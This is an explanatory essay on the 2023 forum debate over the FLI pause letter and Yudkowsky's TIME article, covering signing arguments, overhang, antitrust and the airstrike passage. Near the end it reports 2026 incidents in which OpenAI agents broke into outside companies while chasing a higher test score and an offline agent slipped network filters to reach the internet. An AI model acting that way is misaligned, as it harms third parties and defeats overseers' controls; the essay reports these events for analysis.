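# The LessWrong and EA Forum debate on the AI pause letter and Yudkowsky's TIME article, March–April 2023

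## What did the pause letter and the TIME article ask for?

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, declined to sign. On March 29 he published an article in TIME magazine calling for a worldwide halt with no end date, backed by military force if necessary. Users of two internet forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), many of whom shared the worry behind both texts, then spent weeks arguing about whether to sign the letter, what Yudkowsky's passage on enforcement meant, whether such a policy could work, and whether speaking this bluntly in public did any good.

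### The forums and the moment

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, one of the two forums in the debate, in 2009 as a discussion site devoted to better reasoning. He started it off with a long series of essays, the Sequences, which regulars still treat as common background. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people want. TIME's editors, on the author page *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, describe him as "widely regarded as a founder of the field".

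The EA Forum is a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good, and many of them rank AI among the most serious threats. The forum's membership overlaps with LessWrong's, and established users can publish the same post on both sites, with separate comments under each copy. Both forums had threads about the letter and about the article.

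The timing owed a lot to GPT-4. OpenAI had put its chatbot ChatGPT online in November 2022, and Murray (2023) put its users at more than 100 million by January. In February a Microsoft chatbot told a journalist to leave his wife. On March 14 OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict and produce more of it), along with a "system card" describing the model's risks. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, counted eleven risks in the card and concluded that no single company could find and fix all the harms of such models. Two launches in four months also shifted the worry from some future system to training runs (the long computations that produce a large model from data) that companies might start that same year.

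### The letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) mainly asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause had to be public, verifiable by outsiders, and include all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

The letter asked labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which is the standard of proof in a criminal trial and a very high bar for software. The OECD's AI principles, which FLI cited in a footnote as precedent, require only that systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk". FLI did not specify a test for whether a system met the letter's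 standard.

The rest of the programme had no six-month limit. FLI wanted researchers to turn from building larger models to making existing ones more accurate, robust, aligned and interpretable (so that people can understand how they reach their outputs). It wanted developers to work with policymakers on:

- new regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
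- watermarks that separate real media from synthetic and help trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy"

FLI gave its reasons mostly as questions. It asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, whether they should automate away all the jobs or build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether they should risk losing control of civilization. FLI said "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. OpenAI had written that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and FLI answered, "That point is now." The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter, and someone who worried only about misinformation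 or unemployment could sign it in good conscience.

On March 31, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) narrowed the request in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It did not want a general halt to AI research or the withdrawal of products already on the market, and it thought the pause would bind only "a very small pool of actors". Nor did it want anyone to drop work on present harms such as discrimination. To define "more powerful than GPT-4", FLI suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for power and setting a threshold, though it named no number. As a precedent, it cited biologists who halted experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s and then met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on rules.

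FLI also conceded in the FAQ that the reforms on its list would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It offered the pause as a way to interrupt the race and gather political will.

FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, saw it only when FLI asked them to sign. In the first days, someone shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready, and pranksters added false names to the list. The count on FLI's site eventually reached 31,810 signatures.

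### The argument in TIME

Yudkowsky opened by granting that a six-month pause would be better than none, and wrote that he had "respect for everyone who stepped up and signed". He did not sign because he thought FLI was "understating the seriousness of the situation and asking for too little".

The FLI letter refers to "human-competitive" systems, while Yudkowsky was concerned with what happens once a system is smarter than any human. He argued that nobody can calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lie, so a lab might cross one without noticing.

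Yudkowsky expected that, by default, such a system would not do what its makers wanted and would not care about people or any other sentient life. It would need no malice to kill people, because "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". He allowed that someone could in principle build an AI that cares, but nobody yet knows how, and researchers cannot read the workings of the "giant inscrutable arrays" of numbers that make up a modern model. Humanity would lose to such an AI, he argued, as a ten-year-old loses to a top chess program. The AI would not stay confined to computers for long, because laboratories already make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences, which would give it a foothold in the physical world. The likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die", which he called the obvious outcome. He gave no figure in TIME for his p(doom), the forums' term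 for a person's own estimate of this extinction risk, but it was plainly very high.

Engineers usually learn from failures, but Yudkowsky argued that nobody would survive the first serious alignment failure to learn from it. Alignment would therefore have to work on the first critical attempt, which he considered an extraordinary thing to ask of any science. He saw no adequate plan for achieving this. OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the alignment work, and DeepMind, he wrote, had no plan at all.

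Yudkowsky argued that six months could not close that gap. More than sixty years had passed between the first proposals for AI and the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. Thirty years is sixty times the pause FLI requested. His estimate is a guess by analogy, without evidence that can be checked, but his argument would hold even if the work took only three years. FLI also conceded in its FAQ that six months was not enough, so the two sides disagreed about whether a short pause would lead to a longer effort or replace one.

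Last, he explained why the labs would not stop by themselves. He wrote that many researchers privately expected a catastrophe but carried on because they believed others would do so even if they quit. This is a collective action problem, in which nobody gains by stopping alone even though everyone might prefer that all stop. He therefore appealed to governments and the public.

The TIME article's case depends mostly on its claim about what superhuman AI would do by default, which Yudkowsky asserted more than he argued for. His arguments are in his earlier writing, much of it on LessWrong, so readers who hadn't seen that work got the conclusion without the reasoning behind it.

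His demands follow from it fairly directly:

- An indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exemption for governments or militaries.
- The shutdown of all large GPU clusters, the big groups of specialised chips on which companies train their models.
- A ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a system, which would fall over the years. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so a fixed ceiling would grow looser with time.
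- Tracking of every GPU sold, and immediate agreements between countries so that forbidden work could not simply move abroad.
- Enforcement against non-signatories, the countries outside the agreement, up to destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

Yudkowsky said he might allow one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology and kept well below the level where it could talk or plan. He would drop the exception at once if it complicated matters. He wrote that if the United States moved first, China would have to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. He did not expect any government to adopt his proposal.

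### What happened when

- **March 22.** The date that FLI's site gives for the letter.
- **March 29.** The letter reaches the public. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) gives this as the day Bengio signed. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, brings the text to the EA Forum at 04:04. TIME publishes Yudkowsky's article, and at 23:30 jacquesthibs (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, posts excerpts there.
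- **March 30.** A reporter quotes Yudkowsky's "literally everyone on Earth will die" to the president's press secretary. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) she laughs, then answers that "there's a comprehensive process in place". The reporter was Peter Doocy of Fox News, as Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, noted. Yudkowsky writes a first clarification, on lawful force.
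- **March 31.** FLI issues its FAQ. Yudkowsky writes a second clarification, on nuclear weapons.
- **April 1.** LessWrong gets a parody of the TIME article from Barnett (2023), in *Shutting down AI is not enough. We need to destroy all technology*.
- **April 4.** Cleo Nardo's *AI Summer Harvest* appears on LessWrong, its title an echo of the letter's closing wish for "a long AI summer".
- **April 12.** FLI publishes its policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*.

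### How to read the threads

Each post and comment on the two forums has a karma score, its upvotes minus its downvotes. Votes from users with more karma count for more, and anyone can cast a "strong" vote. On the scale in LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, a strong vote counts for 1 point from a newcomer, 6 from a user with 1,000 karma and 10 from one with 25,000, up to a maximum of 16. A comment's score of +30 could therefore come from thirty newcomers or from strong votes by three users with 25,000 karma.

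Karma also isn't officially a measure of agreement. The LessWrong team asks people to upvote what they want to see more of, and the EA Forum guidelines discourage strong downvotes that merely express disagreement. The EA Forum threads on the letter and the article stood at +220 and +212, so both got a lot of attention, but the scores reveal very little about which proposal readers preferred. Comments have a separate agreement vote, which doesn't affect karma or display order. For instance, Wil Perkins objected to showing the article to outsiders in a comment under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. The comment fell to −8, but Vasco Grilo upvoted it while disagreeing with it. Another user, Larks, observed that the two kinds of vote normally move together, so in practice karma partly reflects agreement.

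Two terms recur in the comments. An overhang is the computing power and better methods that could accumulate during a pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. The Overton window is the range of policies that people can discuss in public without being dismissed as ridiculous.

LessWrong had a flood of newcomers that spring who, according to *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, came more for AI than for the site's standards of argument. So a moderator posted a note under the site's copy of the TIME article. The moderator wrote that some arguments on LessWrong count as "reasonably settled" and that people should not have to repeat them endlessly. Commenters could dispute whether a high risk of catastrophe justified this government response, but arguments about the basics of AI risk belonged in a separate open thread. The moderator called doubts about Yudkowsky's confidence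 "somewhat on the fence" and said anyone who raised them should give their own estimate and address the usual counterarguments.

One commenter replied that disagreement with Yudkowsky might now "be conflated with not being up-to-speed on the Sequences". Another thought this fear was overblown, since the moderators seemed to be targeting off-topic and low-effort comments, and a well-informed post against the doom view had recently earned decent karma. A third partly agreed with the first, saying that parts of the Sequences are theorems and rejecting those does suggest a misunderstanding, but that reasonable people disagree about many other claims. The moderators' impatience is understandable, since one user in the discussion of *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* described having to answer, yet again, newcomers who proposed simply unplugging the computer. But the rule sent people who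 rejected Yudkowsky's premise to another page, so a shortage of such objections under the LessWrong copy is poor evidence that its readers accepted the premise.

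## Was the pause letter worth signing?

Most of the early comments on LessWrong were critical of the letter, while the four comments with the most karma under Stein-Perlman's EA Forum post all welcomed it. Few people on either forum thought the labs would comply, so commenters mostly argued about what else the letter might do.

### The case for signing

One LessWrong commenter thought the letter was useful because it put on record an expert position that scientists, politicians and journalists who wanted to work on AI risk could cite. On the EA Forum, Chris Leong granted that the timing might be poor but pointed out that FLI could not take the letter back, and that it is hard to get people to do the same thing twice. He saw the choice as whether to support this letter, since a better one might never come.

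Geoffrey Miller signed for a moral reason. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, he wrote, and their AI industry was imposing an extinction risk on the other 96% without asking them. He compared the fear of China to the fears of Germany and the Soviet Union that had justified building the atomic and hydrogen bombs. He thought neither country had been close to building its own. The hydrogen bomb is a weak example, because the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, nine months after the first American test.

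The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) gave the fullest defence in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. He expected the pause itself to have very little effect on the pace of AI, but he wanted the precedent it would set. He argued that companies often fail to coordinate because each doubts that the others will, and that even a small first success would reduce that doubt. He agreed with Jess Riedel that anyone who wants coordination later has to start while it still seems too early, as the biologists did at Asilomar.

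A signatory need not agree with every line. Mowshowitz reports that Nate Soares of MIRI signed because the letter was a step in the right direction, although Soares thought it too weak and preferred the TIME article. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, also signed with reservations. Yudkowsky agreed with Soares about the danger but did not sign, so a high p(doom) did not determine whether someone signed. A LessWrong commenter defended a stricter view, arguing that people can support a policy without signing a flawed argument for it, and that holding out for better arguments is itself a kind of support.

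### One refusal, step by step

One LessWrong commenter changed their reasons for not signing the letter but still refused. They liked the idea of a six-month pause and would have signed a letter that asked only for that, but they did not believe that any audit or protocol could show future AI systems to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

They then imagined the letter succeeding. The labs pause, agree on protocols and announce that these meet the standard. A signatory objects that no such protocols exist. The labs could fairly ask why that person had signed a letter saying such protocols could be found within six months, and would have reason to distrust what the person said next.

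Someone replied that FLI had asked for *at least* six months, so a person who thought the protocols were impossible could read the letter as a call for an indefinite pause. The first commenter admitted misreading the letter, but still found something worrying in its trust in government and decided to think about it overnight.

The next day they refused again, this time because of the letter's call for government involvement. They did not see tech leaders being unelected as the problem, since they often found such people's judgment better than that of elected officials. They also disliked the line asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act. They said that FLI had no power to make that happen, and that if it did happen they expected corruption and chaos, as in the response to Covid. At present, they argued, one could at least argue with the people making the decisions.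 They praised other parts of the letter and said that concrete, realistic stories of government involvement going well might change their mind.

The "at least" reply answers only half of the first objection. It removes the deadline, but the letter still implies that researchers can eventually write such protocols. Another commenter made the more useful point that testers can sometimes show that a system is too weak to do serious harm, but nobody yet had a test to show that a capable system was aligned. Even the weaker kind of test was inadequate. The nonprofit ARC had checked GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release, but Mowshowitz noted that ARC tested a less capable version than the final one. OpenAI also gave the model plug-ins less than two weeks after launch.

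On government, JWS answered on the EA Forum that having neither a public letter nor government action didn't lead "anywhere good" either, and wondered whether British and American readers had different expectations of the state. Mowshowitz replied that the first pause would not involve government. At most four organisations could train anything beyond GPT-4 in the next six months, and they could agree not to. FLI hoped for this, but the letter names a government moratorium as the fallback, so the commenter who refused to sign had read that part correctly.

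Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, later gave a different reason to doubt that six months would have achieved much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues for slowing down now but says a pause "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning powerful ones. He compares studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a serious point about alignment research, though Amodei's own company would have been asked to stop. It is less persuasive about coordination, because the labs still had no way to verify one another's pauses in 2026 and could have started developing one with weaker models.

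### Mixed worries and an impossible standard

Many critics disliked that the letter listed propaganda and lost jobs alongside extinction. Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, thought the two groups of problems needed very different responses. He was confident that FLI had mixed them deliberately, since a pause in training was the only available step that might help with both. A LessWrong commenter saw an advantage in combining them, because worries about the near future reach a wider audience and would deserve attention even if human survival were certain.

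The letter's mix of extinction and other worries had limited success in winning allies. The linguist Emily Bender attacked the letter for its links to longtermism, the view that the far future should matter greatly in present decisions. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said it focused on speculative risks and ignored harms that were already happening. The mix also made it easy for Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, to ask whether the same reasoning would have paused the printing press. Mowshowitz firmly answered no where extinction is the worry, but admitted that for the other worries the answer was "kind of, yeah".

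The mixture also affected the burden of proof. FLI wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Mowshowitz called this his biggest worry about the letter and thought it close to a ban, since no technology with wide social effects could pass such a test in advance. He would have asked developers to be certain that a system could be contained and posed no existential risk. His version covers fewer harms but requires certainty rather than confidence, and it might have stopped just as many models because so little could be proved about them. He also said that people who want a ban should ask for one openly, as Yudkowsky had.

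### False names and mixed motives

The false signatures also did some damage. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic about extinction risk, appeared on the list without having signed, and said so on Twitter. FLI removed him, but one LessWrong commenter said most of the reputational harm had already been done. Another commenter had helped run an earlier petition in which one of two organisers read every name before it went up. They estimated that emailing the prominent signatories would have caused a delay of 6 to 48 hours. FLI had published names first and deleted the fakes afterwards. It soon added an email check, and Larks suggested that the early leak had caught FLI unprepared.

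This matters for the letter because its supporters said its main value was that people could cite the names on it, though it doesn't affect whether a pause was a good idea.

Some readers also doubted the motives of the real signatories. One LessWrong commenter complained that most of them had fallen behind OpenAI. On the EA Forum, Will Aldred shared a report that Musk had left OpenAI after failing to take control of it, and later added that Musk had registered a new AI company on March 9, before the letter came out. Aldred thought the rivalry was perhaps 20% of the reason the letter existed, but he had still signed it.

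### Would a pause have burned OpenAI's lead?

A more substantial objection came from people who were glad that OpenAI was ahead. A company with a comfortable lead can slow down later, when safety requires it, and its rivals have less reason to rush if they cannot catch up. One LessWrong commenter argued that the letter would use up OpenAI's lead too soon. Only OpenAI had reached the letter's capability limit, so only OpenAI would have to stop, while Google's DeepMind and the others might assign a couple of teams to safety and otherwise carry on. The pause could then end with several companies at about the same level.

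An invented example shows how much is at stake. Suppose the leader has just reached GPT-4's level and makes no progress during a six-month pause, while rivals may train up to that level. The leader then loses either its whole lead or six months, whichever is smaller:

- With a 12-month lead, the rivals gain six months and are still six months behind.
- With a 3-month lead, the rivals reach the ceiling after three months and have to wait there too. The lead falls to zero.

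In this example, the pause does the most harm when the lead is already small. But a three-month lead would have given little time for caution anyway. Mowshowitz made roughly this point when he wrote that if six months would cut into the lead, "the lead wasn't worth much".

His main reply was that the leader would keep making progress during the pause. OpenAI could continue gathering data, fine-tuning GPT-4 (training it further for particular uses) and improving its methods. It could then train GPT-5 six months late but with almost six months of extra progress. If it made five months' progress during the pause, a 12-month lead would shrink only to 11. He also doubted that OpenAI was ahead in the ways that mattered, and noted that the objection assumes the leader would voluntarily give up its lead at the right moment.

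However, another LessWrong commenter refused to sign because they expected exactly this substitution. They thought the path to dangerous AI ran mainly through research and only later through scaling up known techniques, so a cap on scaling would push talented people towards the work the commenter most wanted to slow. The more of its lead OpenAI keeps by improving its methods, the less the pause slows anything down. Mowshowitz could accept that because he wanted the precedent, but it is a good reason not to sign for someone who wanted the six-month delay itself.

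### Overhang, then and in September

Critics also worried about overhang, the sudden jump that might follow a pause. Mowshowitz took this seriously for long pauses but not for six months, and the arithmetic supports him. If the computing power a lab could afford doubled every year (again, an illustrative figure), the lab could jump to about 1.4 times as much after a six-month pause and 32 times as much after a five-year pause.

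Most people who supported the letter wanted a pause longer than six months, so the debate resumed. In September 2023 the EA Forum held an AI Pause Debate Week, which opened with posts by David Manheim on how a pause might work, Nora Belrose on its risks and Thomas Larsen on a concrete policy. In a comment on the announcement, one user warned that people were using "overhang" in several senses. By then it usually meant how much labs could quickly enlarge their biggest training run once a ban ended.

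Another idea in that discussion was a soft pause, with a limit on computing power that rises a little every year. As chips get cheaper, a fixed limit becomes easier for rogue developers to get around. A rising limit would also gradually release computing power that would otherwise build up during a pause. The soft pause is meant to avoid a sudden jump while AI keeps advancing, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to stop the advance and had asked for a ceiling that falls. Another commenter pointed out that nobody yet knew how to hold a pause for more than a few years, because better hardware and algorithms would eventually put frontier models within reach of many more people.

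### Mowshowitz's verdict

Mowshowitz was in favour of the letter. He thought it had real flaws and did not expect the pause to happen, but he was happy that it existed and that people were saying openly what they believed.

He also thought it reasonable to object that regulation had a poor record, that long-term enforcement would require frightening measures, that the standard of proof was impossible to meet, or that the letter mixed different risks, and to worry about overhang and OpenAI's lead. He added that anyone who thought human-level AI was far off, or that language models did not lead to it, probably shouldn't support the letter. He had no patience with complaints that FLI had marketed it badly, recruited the wrong signatories or failed to fit every policy detail into a page and a half. He wrote that people who will sign only once all the details are settled "can't coordinate, and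 won't".

His treatment of the complaint that six months would achieve little is less convincing. He listed it among the bad objections with a curt "Yes, we know." This dismissal is fair only if the precedent is worth having by itself, which the people making the complaint often doubted.

The bad list also included a claim he had heard at a gathering, that companies could not legally agree to such a pause or put anything ahead of their core business. He called it "simply false".

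### Could the labs lawfully have agreed?

Mowshowitz had treated two legal claims as one. Miller made the first on the EA Forum, writing that American companies had a duty to shareholders to put quarterly profits before human survival. He withdrew it after MaxRa linked to a source contradicting it. Jason added that there is pretty clearly no duty to maximise short-term profit, although shareholders would soon replace most boards that seriously cut into earnings. Mowshowitz was largely right on this claim.

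An agreement between competing labs to pause could raise antitrust problems. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against their harms, but they usually condemn a deal between rivals to limit output without considering its justification. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts could treat a formal pause as such a deal. A safety defence might not help, because the Supreme Court once rejected one from engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves. A lab that pauses on its own runs little antitrust risk, since the offence requires an agreement.

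FLI wanted a pause that was public, verifiable and joined by all the key actors. Commitments and verification would make a pause hold, but Felstead points out that a plaintiff would also use them to prove an agreement. So Mowshowitz was too quick to dismiss this part of the claim.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs asked Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On September 12, Amodei published his essay, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies in federal court in California. They argue that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made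 illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for an exemption.

Amodei had anticipated the problem, and his essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the work could start without one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. In November Amodei followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation. Felstead notes that companies obeying a legal duty to stop are not conspiring, so a law would be the safer route.

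Press coverage of the suit is mostly from the days after the filing and reports no ruling. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the four executives' public agreement was an agreement in the legal sense. But the case shows that a lab's lawyers would have had reason to worry in 2023.

### Would any lab have stopped?

Felstead writes that no lab stopped in response to the letter because none could be confident that the others would follow. The sceptics of 2023 were right about that, but some also doubted that a leading lab would ever stop training.

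In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On August 18 ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that the company had paused part of its training. On September 20 an agent that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network filters and reached the public internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it decided to halt the affected run and then all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools.

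The September pause went further than the letter in one respect, because the letter would have let labs keep testing and using their existing models. Otherwise it was much smaller, because only OpenAI stopped. OpenAI acted because its own controls had failed, and it could restart only after closing the gap and testing the system again. FLI had wanted all the leading labs to stop before anything went wrong, and to stay stopped while outsiders helped write rules for everyone.

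## Was the airstrike passage a call for violence, and could such a threat work?

The two most quoted sentences of the TIME article are about enforcement. In the first, Yudkowsky wrote that if "a country outside the agreement" was building a GPU cluster, governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the moratorium, and should be willing to bomb the datacenter. In the second, he wanted diplomats to make clear that preventing extinction by AI ranked "above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear powers would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

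### Three readings

Some readers thought the passage described ordinary treaty enforcement. One of them, the EA Forum user RedStateBlueState, thought people were reading far too much into it. In jacquesthibs's thread, David Mathers pointed out that a treaty normally binds only the countries that sign it, and Yudkowsky had written about a country outside the agreement. He added that the phrase "with teeth", which Yudkowsky's defenders were using, hid the fact that enforcement meant acts of war.

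Others read the passage as a nuclear threat. According to VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that continued their research.

On March 30, titotal (2023) argued in *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy* that the passage only made sense as a threat to bomb datacenters in nuclear-armed countries, and offered to edit the post if that reading was wrong. Yudkowsky confirmed the reading in a note on March 31, writing that the allies should destroy such a datacenter even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them in reply. He said that any nuclear exchange would start with the other side. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first, and saw no reason to use one on a datacenter when a conventional bomb would do.

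He also conceded that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and that an alliance announcing it will strike a non-signatory is doing something "extraordinary". He thought a plan that needed every country to sign voluntarily was impossible. Some of his defenders had conceded less. Hours earlier, Rob Bensinger had written on the EA Forum that Yudkowsky was proposing nothing unusual for someone who thinks advanced AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

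The passage was less clear than Yudkowsky believed. He thought it was clear to anyone who had not already heard a false account of it. But Daniel_Eth, who spent much of the EA Forum discussion defending him, had assumed that the response might include nuclear weapons, perhaps against hardened datacenters, and took this back on April 1 because of the clarification.

A tweet by Yudkowsky added to the confusion. Asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent advanced AI, he answered that enough should survive, with a food supply, to keep the species going, since there would then still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". A LessWrong commenter who quoted the tweet said that Yudkowsky later deleted it for fear that people would take it as support for a nuclear first strike. The commenter didn't read it that way, but thought it showed that Yudkowsky would accept nuclear devastation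 to prevent advanced AI.

Yudkowsky made a different claim in the tweet than in the article. A country can threaten something terrible so that it never has to do it, as nuclear powers do, without preferring that outcome to the alternative. In the tweet, Yudkowsky stated that preference. Devin Kalish, who was fairly comfortable with the article, called the tweet "quite bad" and argued that the policy didn't need it. Mowshowitz, in an April post on the article, blamed Yudkowsky's habit of answering every hypothetical question, including obvious traps. He thought at least two of the answers were wrong and unwise to give, and chose not to quote the worst examples.

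### Is a conditional airstrike violence?

Yudkowsky had addressed the word "violence" in his note of March 30. He wrote that all law rests on force, because people who break it go to jail and the police may shoot those who try to escape. An effective treaty, he wrote, may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He had spelled out these consequences because he thought honest political writers should, and he resented critics who used his frankness against him. He argued that people who say they oppose violence usually mean unlawful force, not the police. He didn't claim that lawful force is always right. He thinks many zoning laws are bad, for instance, but he argued that someone who shoots a city councillor for enforcing them can't fairly call the councillor violent.

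On LessWrong, one commenter said the passage was "not in any way a call for violence", because treaties with clear enforcement terms make wars less likely. Another answered that it "absolutely" was one, because a group of countries that threatens to bomb a country which never agreed to the rules is imposing its will, much like a robber who demands your money or your life. The second commenter added that people who think the violence is justified should say so.

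Several users tried to settle the question by defining "a call for violence." One granted that the passage was, strictly speaking, a conditional call for violence, but said that people keep the phrase for unusual cases and don't apply it to a ban on chemical weapons. A critic compared the proposal to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a preventive war, which a country starts to stop a threat from growing rather than to answer an attack. The critic said that calling for that invasion was plainly calling for violence, even though respectable people did it. Someone else objected that a missile strike on a single site is not a war.

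Mowshowitz sided with Yudkowsky. He said a "call for violence" commonly means a call for unlawful acts, for a particular imminent attack, or for launching a war. He argued that governments threaten to bomb a datacenter so that nobody builds it, just as police are ready to shoot bank robbers so that people don't rob banks. But because his definition includes launching a war, whether the passage meets it still depends on whether a raid on a nuclear power would start one.

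Critics were right that the airstrike passage called for violence in the plain sense of the word, but defenders had a point about what the word usually implies. Someone who heard only that Yudkowsky had called for violence would probably imagine a man with a bomb, which he had not proposed. The more useful objection is that he didn't justify the word "lawful" in "lawful force". A national law comes from a legislature that has authority over the people it binds, and he didn't identify a similar source of authority for a coalition to bomb a country that had refused to join.

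### Who could give the order?

Kalish thought critics should concentrate on when a group of countries gains the right to threaten those outside a treaty. He asked whether NATO, if it adopted the treaty, would have any more right to threaten China than the mafia has to threaten AI developers, and whether NATO and China together could then threaten Russia. Kalish suspected that the answer changes as more countries join, but nobody can say how many countries, or how much of the world's population, it takes. Kalish thought this was a problem for everyone who distinguishes state force from private violence.

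A LessWrong commenter had imagined the UN Security Council ordering the strike. That would make it lawful under the UN Charter, but the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto the Council's decisions. The Council could therefore authorise a raid on a small country, but not on any of the countries most likely to build a dangerous system. The same commenter also noted that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets those five keep their weapons, while under an AI treaty the enforcers would have to give up the forbidden technology too.

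A Russian reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether its supporters would back bombing an American datacenter if China and Russia signed and the United States refused. An American said yes, even if the bombs killed many people nearby. Another user said yes, if diplomacy had failed first, and compared the strike to destroying a laboratory making a perfectly lethal virus. Both answers apply the same standard to the United States, but they don't make an American government any more likely to accept such a strike.

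Yudkowsky cited Israel's destruction of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981 as his precedent. On the EA Forum, JWS added Israel's 2007 raid on a suspected reactor in Syria and observed that neither attack had led to a war. Jason replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. He wrote that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia, whatever Putin did.

Jason's objection is strong, because the disputed sentence was about accepting a risk of nuclear retaliation and neither raid carried that risk. Osirak is also an awkward example of lawful force, because the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. The raid may not even have succeeded. Yudkowsky wrote that without it Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, but some historians think it pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret weapons programme.

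### Would a nuclear power back down?

titotal allowed that the proposal might make sense for someone whose p(doom) was near 100%, and wrote for the majority of EA Forum readers, whose figure was much lower. The main argument was that nuclear powers don't give in to ultimatums. Suppose Xi Jinping gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or China would bomb the datacenters of Silicon Valley. titotal put the chance that Washington would comply at under 1%. China might be bluffing, and giving in would invite more demands, from China and from everyone else who had watched the threat work. The United States would be more likely to speed up its research and hide its datacenters. At the deadline China would either back down or risk nuclear war, and the danger from AI would be no smaller.

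Daniel_Eth replied that a government would not start with an ultimatum. It would ask politely, then try diplomacy, sanctions and military threats, offering rewards along the way, and would use force only if all of this failed. RobertM denied that the policy was blackmail, because a blackmailer who succeeds comes back for more, while this coalition would want only a world in which no datacenter can carry out the forbidden training runs. RobertM admitted that a target might not understand this, and probably wouldn't in the world of 2023.

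titotal answered with a comparison. Take two treaties that are identical except that one has a clause about bombing datacenters in nuclear-armed countries. Both allow diplomacy and sanctions, so Daniel_Eth's earlier steps can't count in favour of the clause. The treaties differ only when a nuclear power builds a cluster and everything else has failed, and then the clause requires the kind of ultimatum that titotal expected to fail. There was one exception. If an AI trained on a GPT-4-sized cluster had already killed millions of people, both sides might regard such clusters as super-weapons, and the threat might work.

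This is the right comparison, but it leaves out deterrence. The clause could affect whether a nuclear power starts building. RobertM had made the related point that what a coalition will do if talks fail affects the talks.

Yudkowsky wrote that both world wars began partly because countries had not made clear what would cause them to fight, so allies who would bomb a Russian datacenter should tell Russia well in advance. This is good advice for allies who have already decided to strike, but it doesn't show that they should decide to.

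### Better options, innocent builders and false alarms

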